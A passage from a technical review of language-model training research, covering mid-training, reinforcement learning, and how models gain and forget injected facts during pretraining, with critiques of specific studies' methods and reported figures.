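Liu and colleagues also compared mid-training with continued pretraining on specialised data alone, using the two smallest model sizes. For the 160-million-parameter model, loss after Python fine-tuning was 2.314 with web text only, 2.219 with continued pretraining on code and 2.134 with mid-training on the 20% code mixture. On GSM8K, the corresponding losses were 1.163, 1.159 and 1.114. They concluded that keeping some general text in the mixture works better than switching entirely to specialised data.

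The comparison varies the learning rate as well as the mixture, though. Liu and colleagues started continued pretraining at 83 billion tokens for code and 105 billion for mathematics, to avoid repeating data in the mid-training mixtures. The learning rate follows a cosine curve, so it had fallen to about a third of its peak when the code run started and a tenth when the mathematics run started. Continued pretraining used about twice as many specialised tokens as mid-training in each case. But if each token is weighted by the learning rate when the model saw it, the mid-trained models had about twice the exposure to code and more than four times the exposure to mathematics, which could explain the result on its own.

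A further experiment varied when the code mixture started, from 12 billion to 105 billion tokens, and its share of code, from 10% to 80%. An 80% share gave the lowest loss on code with the earliest start, but did substantially worse than 10% with the latest. Raising the share did not compensate for starting later. Loss was higher with 20% code starting at 63 billion tokens than with 10% starting at 42 billion, and higher still with 30% starting at 84 billion. Liu and colleagues suggest a "plasticity window", after which the model adapts less easily to new data.

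The falling learning rate probably explains part of this, because the 30% run had only about half the weighted exposure of the 10% run. It does not explain why 80% code did worse than 10% from the same late starting point, even though both runs had the same learning rates. Perhaps the abrupt change disrupted the model and left it too little time to recover. A researcher who adds documents late cannot assume that a higher share will have a stronger effect.

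On a larger model, mid-training worked better when it started later. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) applied one mid-training recipe at three points in the development of Granite-4 Micro, a 3-billion-parameter IBM model. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the model scored 77.4 when mid-training followed long-context training, compared with 65.9 and 61.7 when it followed two earlier pretraining phases. But the final base model was already better at mathematics. It scored 16.1 on the 2024 AIME competition without this mid-training, while the two earlier checkpoints scored 9.4 and 10.0 with it. Runwal and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the starting model may account for the apparent effect of timing.

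### Reinforcement learning after mid-training

In their main experiments, presented at ICML, Runwal and colleagues tested how mid-training affects later RL. They mid-trained seven base models of 3 to 24 billion parameters, each on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, science and some conversations, and then applied RL. Granite-3.3 8B's average score on six reasoning tests rose from 11.2 to 29.5 with mid-training and to 41.8 after RL. Over the same stages, Llama 3.1 8B went from 7.5 to 21.1 to 29.7, and Mistral 7B from 9.2 to 25.1 to 35.1.

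Models did much worse when they went through RL without this mid-training. Granite scored about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 in code and 5 in science than it did with both stages. Three of the four base models that went straight to RL stayed near zero on AIME. The fourth, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, made moderate progress, and Runwal and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data contained stronger mathematics. If so, pretraining had already given Nemotron-H some of what the others got from mid-training.

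The paper gives final average scores of 29 to 42 for the models with mid-training. IBM Research mistakenly reports that these models scored 29 to 42 points higher than models that learned from the same data through RL. The two groups also learned from different data. Mid-training added billions of tokens, including worked solutions from datasets made for post-training, while RL used problems that the models had to solve themselves.

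The choice of RL problems also put the base models at a disadvantage. Runwal and colleagues picked mathematics problems that the mid-trained Granite solved exactly once in 16 attempts. A base model would probably solve many of these less often or never, and when every attempt fails, RL has no correct answer to reinforce. A fairer test would use problems of suitable difficulty for each model. It would also include a model trained on the same worked solutions in SFT before RL, since the existing comparison cannot separate the benefit of those solutions from the benefit of learning them in mid-training.

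A better-controlled experiment varied whether science data appeared in mid-training, in RL or in both. These are the scores on GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing scores 25.

| Mid-training data | RL data | Granite-3.3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code | No RL | 19.0 | 19.5 | 16.0 |
| Mathematics, code, science | No RL | 29.1 | 21.0 | 24.1 |
| Mathematics, code | Mathematics, code | 35.5 | 23.1 | 29.1 |
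| Mathematics, code | Mathematics, code, science | 35.7 | 24.8 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics, code, science | Mathematics, code | 52.9 | 34.0 | 40.9 |
| Mathematics, code, science | Mathematics, code, science | 51.5 | 36.0 | 41.8 |

Adding science data to mid-training raised the final score by 11 to 17 points, while adding it to RL changed the score by about 2 points at most. This is the study's best evidence that RL could not make up for something missing from mid-training. However, the two stages also used different forms of data, with worked reasoning in mid-training and about 17,000 science questions in RL.

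In the Llama column, science data made a difference of only 1.5 points before RL but about 11 points after it. An injection experiment that tests only the base model could therefore miss an effect that appears after post-training.

*OctoThinker* found the same problem with base-model tests. Its team first compared how two open models responded to RL on mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B learned to write longer, coherent solutions, while Llama-3.2-3B tended to give a final answer at once and then repeat itself up to the length limit. The team then mid-trained Llama on 100 billion tokens of mathematical web text and ran RL from checkpoints at 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens. The last two scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better after it. Runwal and colleagues concluded from base-model scores that the benefits of mid-training largely levelled off by about 27 billion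 tokens, so they may have underestimated the value of a longer run.

*OctoThinker* trained its final models on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion at a falling rate with one of three mixtures: long worked solutions, short ones or both. Before RL, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on long solutions averaged 23.5 on four core mathematics tests, compared with 25.5 for short solutions and 27.3 for both. After RL, it was slightly ahead of the other two and level with Qwen2.5-3B. Long solutions had made RL unstable in earlier trials, and the team had to change the prompt and raise the length limit gradually. The comparison with Qwen shows that extra training can close the gap between the two families in mathematics, but the original Llama did not get the same amount of extra training in any other form.

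### Changes in the weights and lost abilities

Runwal and colleagues also argue, based on how much the weights change, that mid-training and RL work through different mechanisms. In Granite-3.3, mid-training moved the weights by about 17.5% of their overall size and changed more than 90% of them noticeably. RL moved them by about 0.03% and left roughly 95% almost unchanged, whether or not mid-training had come first. A large difference is unsurprising, since developers usually run RL at much lower learning rates. The OctoThinker team, for example, used 0.000001 for RL and a peak of 0.00003 in its shorter mid-training runs. Such a small update explains why RL might not repair a poor starting point, but it does not show that only mid-training can provide a good one. Runwal and colleagues say the causal mechanism has not yet been established.

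Part of the gain comes from a change in how the models answer. IBM Research reports that Granite-3.3's average response on MATH500 grew from 120 tokens to 2,254 after mid-training, and its pass rate rose from 16.9% to 75.5%. Nemotron-H also wrote much longer answers, but its pass rate fell from 66.6% to 61.6% before RL raised it to 83.0%. In the study's main evaluation, which used different settings, mid-training raised the same model's MATH500 score from 49.5 to 76.6. Some of these scores therefore depend heavily on how the test elicits an answer.

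Mid-training can also remove abilities. After mid-training on 8k-token sequences, Granite-3.3's score on the long-input test RULER fell from 59.1 to 6.5 at 128k tokens, although *PRISM* claims gains "while preserving everything they already knew" in its lay summary on the ICML website. Mixing the new weights with 15% of the old ones and then training briefly on long sequences raised the score to 42.2. General web text in the training data had protected most short-input scores, but it could not protect the long-input ability because none of the training sequences were long enough to exercise it.

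### Mid-training and reinforcement learning with equal compute

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, gave mid-training and RL the same kind of problem and the same total compute, which removed two of the weaknesses in the PRISM comparison. They trained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic stories, in which the number of operations sets the difficulty. Pretraining covered 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Mid-training and RL both concentrated on problems with 11 to 14, and the hardest tests had 15 to 20. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right.

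They converted RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens with the formula

T_RL ≈ (5/3) · N · r · L

where N is the number of problems, r the number of attempts at each and L the length of a sequence. The factor of 5/3 comes from counting operations. Ordinary training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, while RL takes 2 to generate the token, 2 to run a reference copy of the model and 6 for the update. With six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, 102,400 problems cost about as much as 2.1 billion tokens of mid-training.

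Zhang and colleagues found that the best split of compute between mid-training and RL depended on how hard the problems were. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending 80% on mid-training and 20% on RL gave the best single-attempt accuracy. On the hardest problems, 20% on mid-training and 80% on RL did best. In the paper's main comparison, mid-training followed by RL outperformed RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

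Part of that advantage disappeared with more compute. At budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, RL alone solved the largest share of the hardest problems when the model had 128 attempts at each. Combining mid-training with RL still worked better when the model had only one attempt. In this setting, mid-training mostly made good answers more reliable and reachable in fewer attempts, and RL could find solutions to hard problems without it. The models already knew all the basic operations, so the result may not hold for a model that lacks relevant facts.

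Another of their experiments did test missing material. Pretraining included story problems in a familiar setting and a varying number of simple problems in a second setting. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, later RL failed to extend the model's skills to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The model needed some exposure before RL, but pretraining provided it without a mid-training stage.

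### Late pretraining under another name

These results fit the view that mid-training is late pretraining with better-chosen data. Liu and colleagues describe mid-training as a way of dividing pretraining into stages, and their strongest result came from introducing code data almost at the start of the run. Nemotron-H's progress in RL and the 1% experiment also suggest that ordinary pretraining can prepare a model for later stages.

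Against this view, the poor result from starting late with 80% code suggests that the order and concentration of data matter, even though the training objective doesn't change. The science experiment with Granite, Llama and Mistral is evidence that RL cannot easily replace earlier training on worked solutions. It doesn't show whether mid-training achieves something pretraining cannot, because it didn't test adding the science data to pretraining.

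To separate the effect of a mid-training stage from the effects of its data and schedule, researchers could train models on the same specialised documents, either in one block or spread through the run, and then give every model the same post-training. The runs would have to match in the number of specialised tokens and the learning rate used on them. With a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, the block can be moved within the period of constant learning rate, and every run can finish with the same decay on ordinary text. If both arrangements gave equal results, "mid-training" would be a convenient name for a choice of data and schedule. If the block did better and kept its advantage after post-training, the stage would have an effect of its own.

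To separate the effects of mid-training from those of post-training, a second experiment would have to give one group of models worked solutions in mid-training and another group the same solutions in SFT. Both groups would need the same amount of general text, and each would need RL problems it could sometimes solve. If the SFT group performed as well as the mid-training group, Runwal's claim would hold only for RL, not for post-training as a whole.

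## How models gain and lose facts during pretraining

When documents about a fact are scattered through pretraining, how well the model recalls the fact at the end depends on how much it learns from each document and how much of that it loses before the next one. Researchers have measured both, mainly by briefly resuming a pretraining run with invented facts added to the data.

### Invented facts in a resumed run

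The method dates from 2024, when Chang, Park and colleagues applied it to OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so OLMo could not have learned the facts earlier. They took checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model after 177 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model at similar points. For each, they restored the optimizer's state and the learning-rate schedule and continued pretraining on the original data, except that the invented passages replaced a small part of some batches.

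Forty of the passages appeared ten times in identical form, and another forty appeared ten times in varying paraphrases. Chang and colleagues spaced these exposures 100 steps apart, from step 0 to step 900. The remaining forty passages appeared only once, at the start. Training then continued without injections until the run reached 2,500 steps. Each step covered about 4.2 million tokens, so the whole run used about 10.5 billion.

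Each passage came with fifteen probes, which are sentences with the ending removed. The score on a probe is the log probability the model gives the missing words. Five memorization probes each repeat a sentence from the passage exactly. For example, one describes Mars undergoing political reform and leaves out "Zorgon's leadership". Five more probes reword those sentences but keep the same endings. The remaining five test composition, which requires the model to combine several sentences. In one of these, the missing words are the name of the agreement that resulted from the government's diplomacy with Jupiter's moons.

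The log probability does not peak immediately after an exposure, because each document also changes the optimizer's state, and through it the updates that follow. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the peak within the next 50 steps. Let ℓ(s) be the log probability at step s, sᵢ the step of exposure i, and pᵢ the step of the peak that follows it. Effectivity is the rise after one exposure:

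E(i) = ℓ(pᵢ) − ℓ(sᵢ)

Retainability is the fraction of the total rise that remains t steps after the last of N peaks:

R(t) = [ℓ(p_N + t) − ℓ(s₁)] / [ℓ(p_N) − ℓ(s₁)]

If the log probability starts at −12, peaks at −8 and later falls to −10, retainability is 0.5.

The log probability jumped after each exposure, then drifted down until the next one. It rose most on memorization probes and least on composition probes. Duplicates produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but the gains from duplicates also faded faster, and the two had reached a similar level by step 2,000.

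Effectivity was higher in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, even at the same learning rate, but it did not rise with more pretraining. The learning rate could have hidden an improvement, since it had fallen from 0.00028 at the early 7B checkpoint to 0.0001 at the late one. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at a constant rate of about 0.0002, with smaller batches to save compute, and again found no improvement. They suggest that larger training sets help because more facts appear often enough for the model to retain them, not because the model becomes better at learning each fact.

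### How quickly the gains fade

Chang and colleagues describe forgetting as a power law, but what they fitted is a straight line in the logarithm of time:

R(t) ≈ c − a·log₁₀ t

where c is a constant and a, the decay constant, measures the speed of forgetting. A power law would be a straight line only if retainability were on a logarithmic scale too, and it would never reach zero. This line does reach zero, at a definite time. The fit was good for memorization and paraphrase probes (R² above 0.80) and looser for composition (above 0.65).

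The paper never states the base of the logarithm, but the appendix implies that it is 10. For duplicated passages at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the memorization line reaches zero at a "log(Tokens)" value of 11.02. In base 10, that is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. With natural logarithms, it would be about 61,000 tokens, which is less than one batch. The decay constant must also be in base 10, because a base-10 line with a slope of 0.25 and a zero at 25,000 steps would be at 1.1 after one step, close to the true starting value of 1. A natural-log line would be at 2.5.

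A decay constant of 0.25 therefore means the model loses 25 percentage points of its gain each time the elapsed time grows tenfold. These are the constants for the 7-billion-parameter model at each checkpoint.

| Training conditions | Injected text | Probe | 177 billion tokens | 500 billion | 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule, full batch | Duplicates | Memorization | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
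| Original schedule, full batch | Paraphrases | Memorization | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Original schedule, full batch | Duplicates | Composition | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Original schedule, full batch | Paraphrases | Composition | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Constant rate, small batch | Duplicates | Memorization | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Constant rate, small batch | Paraphrases | Memorization | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
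| Constant rate, small batch | Duplicates | Composition | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Constant rate, small batch | Paraphrases | Composition | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The late checkpoint forgot memorized duplicates more slowly than the earlier checkpoints on the original schedule, but faster at a constant learning rate. This supports Chang and colleagues' view that the lower rate caused the slower forgetting. At a constant rate, further pretraining doesn't slow forgetting for memorization, but the composition constants do fall, contrary to their conclusion that forgetting never slows. The advantage of paraphrases over duplicates is less certain than the full-batch figures suggest, because it nearly disappears for memorization in the small-batch runs.

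### A threshold for repeated exposures

If a model forgets everything about a fact before it sees the fact again, the gains can't accumulate. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between exposures that still allows learning, and they roughly estimate it from the point where the line reaches zero.

A simple model shows how the spacing matters. Suppose each exposure raises the log probability by E, and a fraction r of the accumulated gain remains when the next exposure arrives. The gain just after each exposure is then

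Gₙ₊₁ = r·Gₙ + E

which levels off at E/(1 − r). With the line for duplicated memorization at 500 billion tokens, the results are as follows.

| Steps between exposures | Tokens between exposures | Fraction remaining | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 billion | 0.60 | 2.5 E |
| 1,000 | 4.2 billion | 0.35 | 1.5 E |
| 10,000 | 42 billion | 0.10 | 1.1 E |
| 25,000 | 105 billion | 0 | 1.0 E |

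When exposures are 25,000 steps apart, the model is no better off after the hundredth than after the first. Shorter intervals may not be enough. If the model needs a gain of 2E to produce the fact, the exposures have to come within about 250 steps of each other, a hundredth of the 25,000-step threshold. This depends on the assumption that the whole accumulated gain starts fading again after each exposure. If each exposure's contribution faded separately along the same line, exposures 250 steps apart would build up to more than 11E. The threshold would be 25,000 steps under both assumptions.

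The threshold also depends on how forgetting continues well beyond the measured range. Chang and colleagues observed forgetting for about 1,600 steps, and their line reaches zero at 25,000 steps only when extrapolated by a factor of about 16. If forgetting instead followed a true power law that matched their line at 100 and 1,600 steps, about 15% of the gain would remain at 25,000 steps, and there would be no strict threshold. Widely spaced exposures would still help, though inefficiently.

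*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* reports evidence from an ordinary pretraining run that fits the general idea. In every language, how often a fact appeared in the corpus was the main influence on whether the model recalled it. The model still recalled some rare facts in languages other than English because it had learned them from English. The relevant interval is therefore probably the gap between any two documents that convey the fact, not between two copies of the same document.

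Batch size changes the threshold too. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch to a sixteenth of its size, the zero point for duplicated memorization at the 500-billion-token checkpoint fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Most of this 37-fold drop occurred because the smaller batch meant 16 times as many updates for the same amount of text. The zero point fell only from 25,000 steps to about 10,800. Each exposure also had a larger immediate effect in the small batches, where the injected passage made up more of the update. An injection experiment with small batches can therefore exaggerate both how much a model learns from a document and how soon it forgets.

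### Facts that arrive before the model can recall them

Even the earliest of these checkpoints had seen well over 100 billion tokens. The early 1-billion-parameter checkpoint was so unstable that most of its forgetting curves fit a straight line poorly. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need a minimum amount of pretraining before it can learn facts reliably.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied that initial period by training small models, usually with 44 million parameters, from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, which the biographies expressed in varying sentences. The tests used sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person, so remembering a particular sentence was not enough.

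The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each attribute value was across the population. A model that has learned only this has a predictable loss. With 100 equally common birthplaces, for example, it would be ln 100, or about 4.6, if each birthplace were one token. The loss then stayed at this level for a long time, and the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The models began to connect individual names with their attributes only after the plateau.

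Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to how a model looks up facts. To predict a birthplace, its attention layers must carry information from the person's name to the position where the birthplace comes next. Until those connections exist, the error from a wrong prediction spreads over irrelevant words and does little to change how the model represents the name. To test this, they trained new models but replaced their attention patterns with those of a reference model at different points in its training. New models generally learned faster when the patterns came from later in the reference model's plateau, and patterns from after the plateau removed the delay.

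This matters for documents spread through a whole run because Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the final model does not retain data from before the end of the plateau, although that data can still help build the connections. Starting with a small group of people and adding the rest later shortened the plateau and left the model with more knowledge overall. A natural corpus contains many kinds of fact, and the plateau may end at a different time for each, so an experiment with a 44-million-parameter model cannot show how much of a production run is too early for the model to retain facts. The answer also depends on whether the test measures recall or recognition. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the two emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes.

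### Whether later checkpoints learn less

Mid-training begins from a model that has already seen trillions of tokens, so a loss of learning ability late in pretraining would affect how well the model learns documents added at that stage. Chang and colleagues found that the immediate gain did not improve as training progressed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, report that models get worse at learning new knowledge as pretraining proceeds, and they propose declining knowledge entropy as a cause.

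Their explanation concerns the feed-forward layers, where much of a model's factual knowledge seems to reside. Such a layer computes

FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Each row of V acts as a stored vector, and f(xKᵀ) supplies the coefficients that determine how much each row contributes. Kim and colleagues averaged the absolute size of each coefficient over 2,000 texts from the training data and converted the averages into shares pᵢ that add up to 1. The knowledge entropy of the layer is

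H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

and the model's total is the sum over its layers. If a layer had four rows and used them equally, H would be 1.39. If one row had 97% of the total and the others 1% each, H would be 0.17. Knowledge entropy fell steadily during the pretraining of both OLMo models. Kim and colleagues argue that a model that relies on fewer rows keeps overwriting them when it learns something new.

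They continued training from checkpoints saved at different points in the run, mainly on abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and inserted invented passages like those Chang and colleagues had used. Later checkpoints learned less from the passages, and their scores on six general tests fell further. Checkpoints from about halfway through pretraining ended with the best results overall. Across checkpoints, entropy correlated at 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting.

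Such high correlations are weak evidence of a cause, because any two quantities that change steadily over the same run will be strongly correlated. As a better test, Kim and colleagues altered the final checkpoint directly, enlarging the weights behind the least-used half of the coefficients. The model then learned more and forgot less. It still did worse than an unaltered mid-run checkpoint with similar entropy, so low entropy can explain only part of the decline.

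The learning rate may explain another part. In the main experiment, training resumed from every checkpoint at a rate of 0.0004, which was a much larger increase for a late checkpoint than for an early one. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern at 0.0001 and 0.001, but even 0.0001 was probably an increase for the final checkpoint of the larger model.

Kim and colleagues' results may also be compatible with Chang and colleagues' findings. Effectivity measures the jump within 50 steps of an exposure, while Kim and colleagues measured what remained at the end of training. A late checkpoint could gain just as much at first and then lose it sooner. The constant-rate figures for memorization support this explanation, but those for composition do not.

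Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied the "catastrophic overtraining" that Mo and colleagues mention in their survey. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on instruction data. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then scored up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though the base model had kept improving. These checkpoints also differed in learning rate, so Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero in every run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate both did more damage to models that had trained for longer.

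They derive a similar effect in a linear network with two layers, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning one more pattern of strength σ reduces the loss by σ², but it also gives noise in the weights another way to do damage. With d dimensions and noise of variance γ², the loss after adding noise changes by at least

(2dγ² − σ)·σ

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 can reduce the loss by as much as 3, while learning one of strength 0.3 increases it by at least 0.06. Past some point, all the remaining patterns are too weak to be worth learning if someone disturbs the weights later.

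These experiments mostly measure how well a model keeps its old abilities, not how well it learns new facts. Springer and colleagues saw overtraining in the 1-billion-parameter model beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter, but saw none in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens. If overtraining depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, the larger model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same point, but nobody has established that it does.

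In the biography experiments, by contrast, the model learned about new people more easily as training went on when Zucchet and colleagues changed the population at regular intervals. But when they fine-tuned a trained model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the original ones within a few hundred steps, and by then it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. It started with confident wrong guesses about the new people, which it first had to unlearn. Mixing in biographies of the original people only partly prevented the loss. The attention patterns remained stable, and a toy network without attention showed the same behaviour, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers. Overall, the evidence that further training can easily damage a model's existing knowledge is stronger than the evidence that models learn more slowly late in training.

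### Tests on newer models

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, applied the injection method to OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that appeared after the models' training data ended, rather than invented passages. They mainly compared document forms and model sizes, so their results don't settle whether a late checkpoint learns less than an early one.

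A large gain in log probability may mean little in practice. In a test that resumed the 7-billion-parameter model under conditions close to its original pretraining, training on repeated copies of the documents raised the average log probability of the missing phrases from −16.3 to −10.0. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts rose only from 34.3% to 37.2%. Assuming natural logarithms, −10 is still a probability of only about 0.00005. Chang and colleagues measured only log probabilities and acknowledge that they did not test what the model writes, so it is unclear how many questions about the facts their models could have answered.

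Log probability can also be misleading after a model forgets a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that a statement can remain more probable than before training even after the model can no longer answer questions about it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of two LLaMA models on updated Wikipedia articles. Recall in the 8-billion-parameter model fluctuated around its starting level, while recall in the 1-billion-parameter model improved for a while and then fell back in the last epochs.

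### Why a resumed checkpoint is not a full run

Chang and colleagues' resumed run lasted 2,500 steps, less than 0.5% of the about 557,000 steps in OLMo-7B's full pretraining. The model saw ten documents containing the same fact within 900 of those 2,500 steps. If the ten documents were spread evenly over full pretraining, they would be about 56,000 steps apart, more than twice the estimated threshold for duplicates. A model that clearly learned a fact in the resumed run might then retain nothing from the first nine documents by the time it saw the tenth.

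The learning rate also changes far more over a full run. For memorized duplicates, the estimated zero point moved from 105 billion tokens at the middle checkpoint to about 390 billion at the late one, where the rate was lower. Facts learned shortly before or during the final decay should therefore last longer, which favours introducing them in mid-training over spreading them evenly over the run. But the model also learns less from each document when the steps are smaller, and none of the resumed runs continued to the end of the decay.

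Forgetting also depends on what the model trains on next. In the resumed runs, the model always trained on more text from the original corpus. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* taught a model one fact and then ten others. Afterwards, the model could answer questions about the first fact 8–9% of the time if the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44–48% of the time if they came as varied examples. The way it had learned the first fact made little difference. A forgetting curve measured on web text may therefore poorly predict forgetting when the next stage consists of mathematics, code or conversations.

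A resumed run also cannot show how early documents affect later learning, because the model had learned nearly everything it knew before it was trained on the invented facts. Measuring this requires starting to add the documents near the beginning of training and tracking the model until the end.

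## How wording, repetition and mixture share affect learning

Moving the same documents from a short fine-tune to a long training run changes several things at once. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 documents of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens. In a small injection experiment, the researcher might mix them with an equal amount of replay data, so that they make up half of the fine-tune. A developer could instead scatter them evenly through 10 trillion tokens of pretraining.

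| | Fine-tune with equal replay | Spread through pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Total training tokens | 10 million | 10 trillion |
| Mixture share of the documents | 50% | 0.00005% |
| Competing tokens per injected token | 1 | 2 million |
| Distance from one document to the next | 1,000 tokens | 1 billion tokens |
| Steps from one document to the next | Usually several documents per step | 250, at 4 million tokens a step |
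| Learning rate | One short schedule | Everything from warmup to final decay |

The developer could raise the share by repeating the documents, but reaching even 1% of the run would take 20,000 copies of each. The effect of the spacing depends on how many claims the documents cover. If all 10,000 documents support one claim, it appears every 250 steps, well within the learnability threshold of about 25,000 steps estimated from Chang and colleagues' forgetting curves. If they cover 100 claims equally, each claim appears every 25,000 steps, which is at that threshold.

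No experiment has varied all of these quantities together, but several have varied one or two of them under controlled conditions.

### Paraphrases and the timing of questions

The wording of documents affects both whether a model remembers the text and whether it can use the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from random weights on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving six attributes, such as a birth date and an employer. They then fine-tuned the models on question-answer pairs about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies the models had seen in pretraining.

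Models trained on one biography per person could recite the text but answered few of the questions. Larger models, longer pretraining and different fine-tuning settings did not fix this. Training on several biographies per person, with varied wording and sentence order, raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%, according to Lee and colleagues.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause with probes, which are simple classifiers that read an attribute from the model's internal activity at a single token. When the model had trained on varied biographies of each person, the probe could read nearly all the attributes from the name alone. With only one biography per person, the information was spread across the other words in the text. That model might have learned an employer as the phrase that follows a particular university and subject, in which case it could not retrieve the employer from a question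 containing only the name.

The timing of the questions mattered too. In another condition, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed question-answer pairs about half of the people into pretraining from the start. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it correctly answered 77.7%. The same kind of question-answer pairs did not have this effect when the model saw them only in instruction tuning.

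Instruction tuning can therefore teach a model to answer questions without making the facts it has already stored easier to retrieve. The model has to see varied wording or questions while it is learning the facts. Mid-training often meets this condition, because many developers now include instructions and question-answer data in the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li compared two training orders, and injection into a post-trained model follows neither, because that model learned to answer questions before it saw the new documents. If it recalls the injected facts, that is weak evidence that a base model would store them in an equally usable form.

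The contrast may be smaller in a real training run. The mixed condition used four question-answer entries for every biography, far more than a normal corpus would contain, and no general web text. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that writing several biographies for some people improved recall for people who had only one. A model in mid-training has already seen many real people described in many ways, so a single wording may work better for it than for their models. However, Lee and colleagues cite a 70-billion-parameter model that recalled only 62.7% of facts after continued pretraining on Wikipedia-style documents, despite sophisticated augmentation.

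Paraphrasing a large document set also takes a lot of computation. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan et al., 2026) proposes a substitute that takes less. It replaces a random subset of the input tokens with other tokens and trains the model to predict the original text. This makes every repetition different, but it adds no new sentences about the fact, so it may not provide everything a paraphrase does.

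### Batch size and auxiliary views

Chang and colleagues found that paraphrases produced smaller immediate gains than exact duplicates, which seems to conflict with the biography results. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to batch size. Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 sequences, while Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 much shorter sequences.

In Lee and colleagues' tests with a batch size of 64, repeating the original documents helped a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for about 20 exposures. After that, its performance on questions that required combining facts dropped sharply. With nine paraphrases of each document, the model kept improving for about 40 exposures. At a batch size of 256, the repeated originals did nearly as well as the paraphrases, probably because the extra general text in each batch also limited overfitting. Paraphrasing may therefore help less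 in pretraining, where batches are much larger, than in a small fine-tune.

They mainly propose adding "auxiliary views", which explain a document's content in another form. They generated textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer threads about each of their 36 papers, court opinions and case reports. Every condition had the same number of injected tokens, so adding these texts meant fewer repetitions of the originals. The results below come from the test that resumed the 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining.

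| Injected text | Log probability of the missing phrase | Accuracy on stated facts | Accuracy on inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Of the four trained models, the one trained only on auxiliary views was the worst at predicting the exact phrases but the best at multiple-choice questions about them, so choosing documents by log probability alone would have led to a different set. The auxiliary views contained the phrases from the factual tests less than a third as often as the originals did, so copying does not explain the model's accuracy.

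In the main experiments, auxiliary views made little difference at 1 billion parameters, but they helped at 7 billion and helped more at larger sizes up to 32 billion. Researchers who test only a small model could therefore reject a document format that would work well on a large one. The strength of the model that wrote the views hardly mattered. The trained model's accuracy on stated facts stayed between 38.5% and 40.5% across eleven generator setups.

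These results all come from dense injection. Lee and colleagues added documents at each of 100 consecutive steps, and in the main 7-billion-parameter experiment the injected text made up about 39% of the tokens. The same amount of text would make up about 10% of the tokens in the larger batches of the resumed run. Nobody has shown that auxiliary views keep their advantage when the views are hundreds or thousands of steps apart.

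### When more repetition does harm

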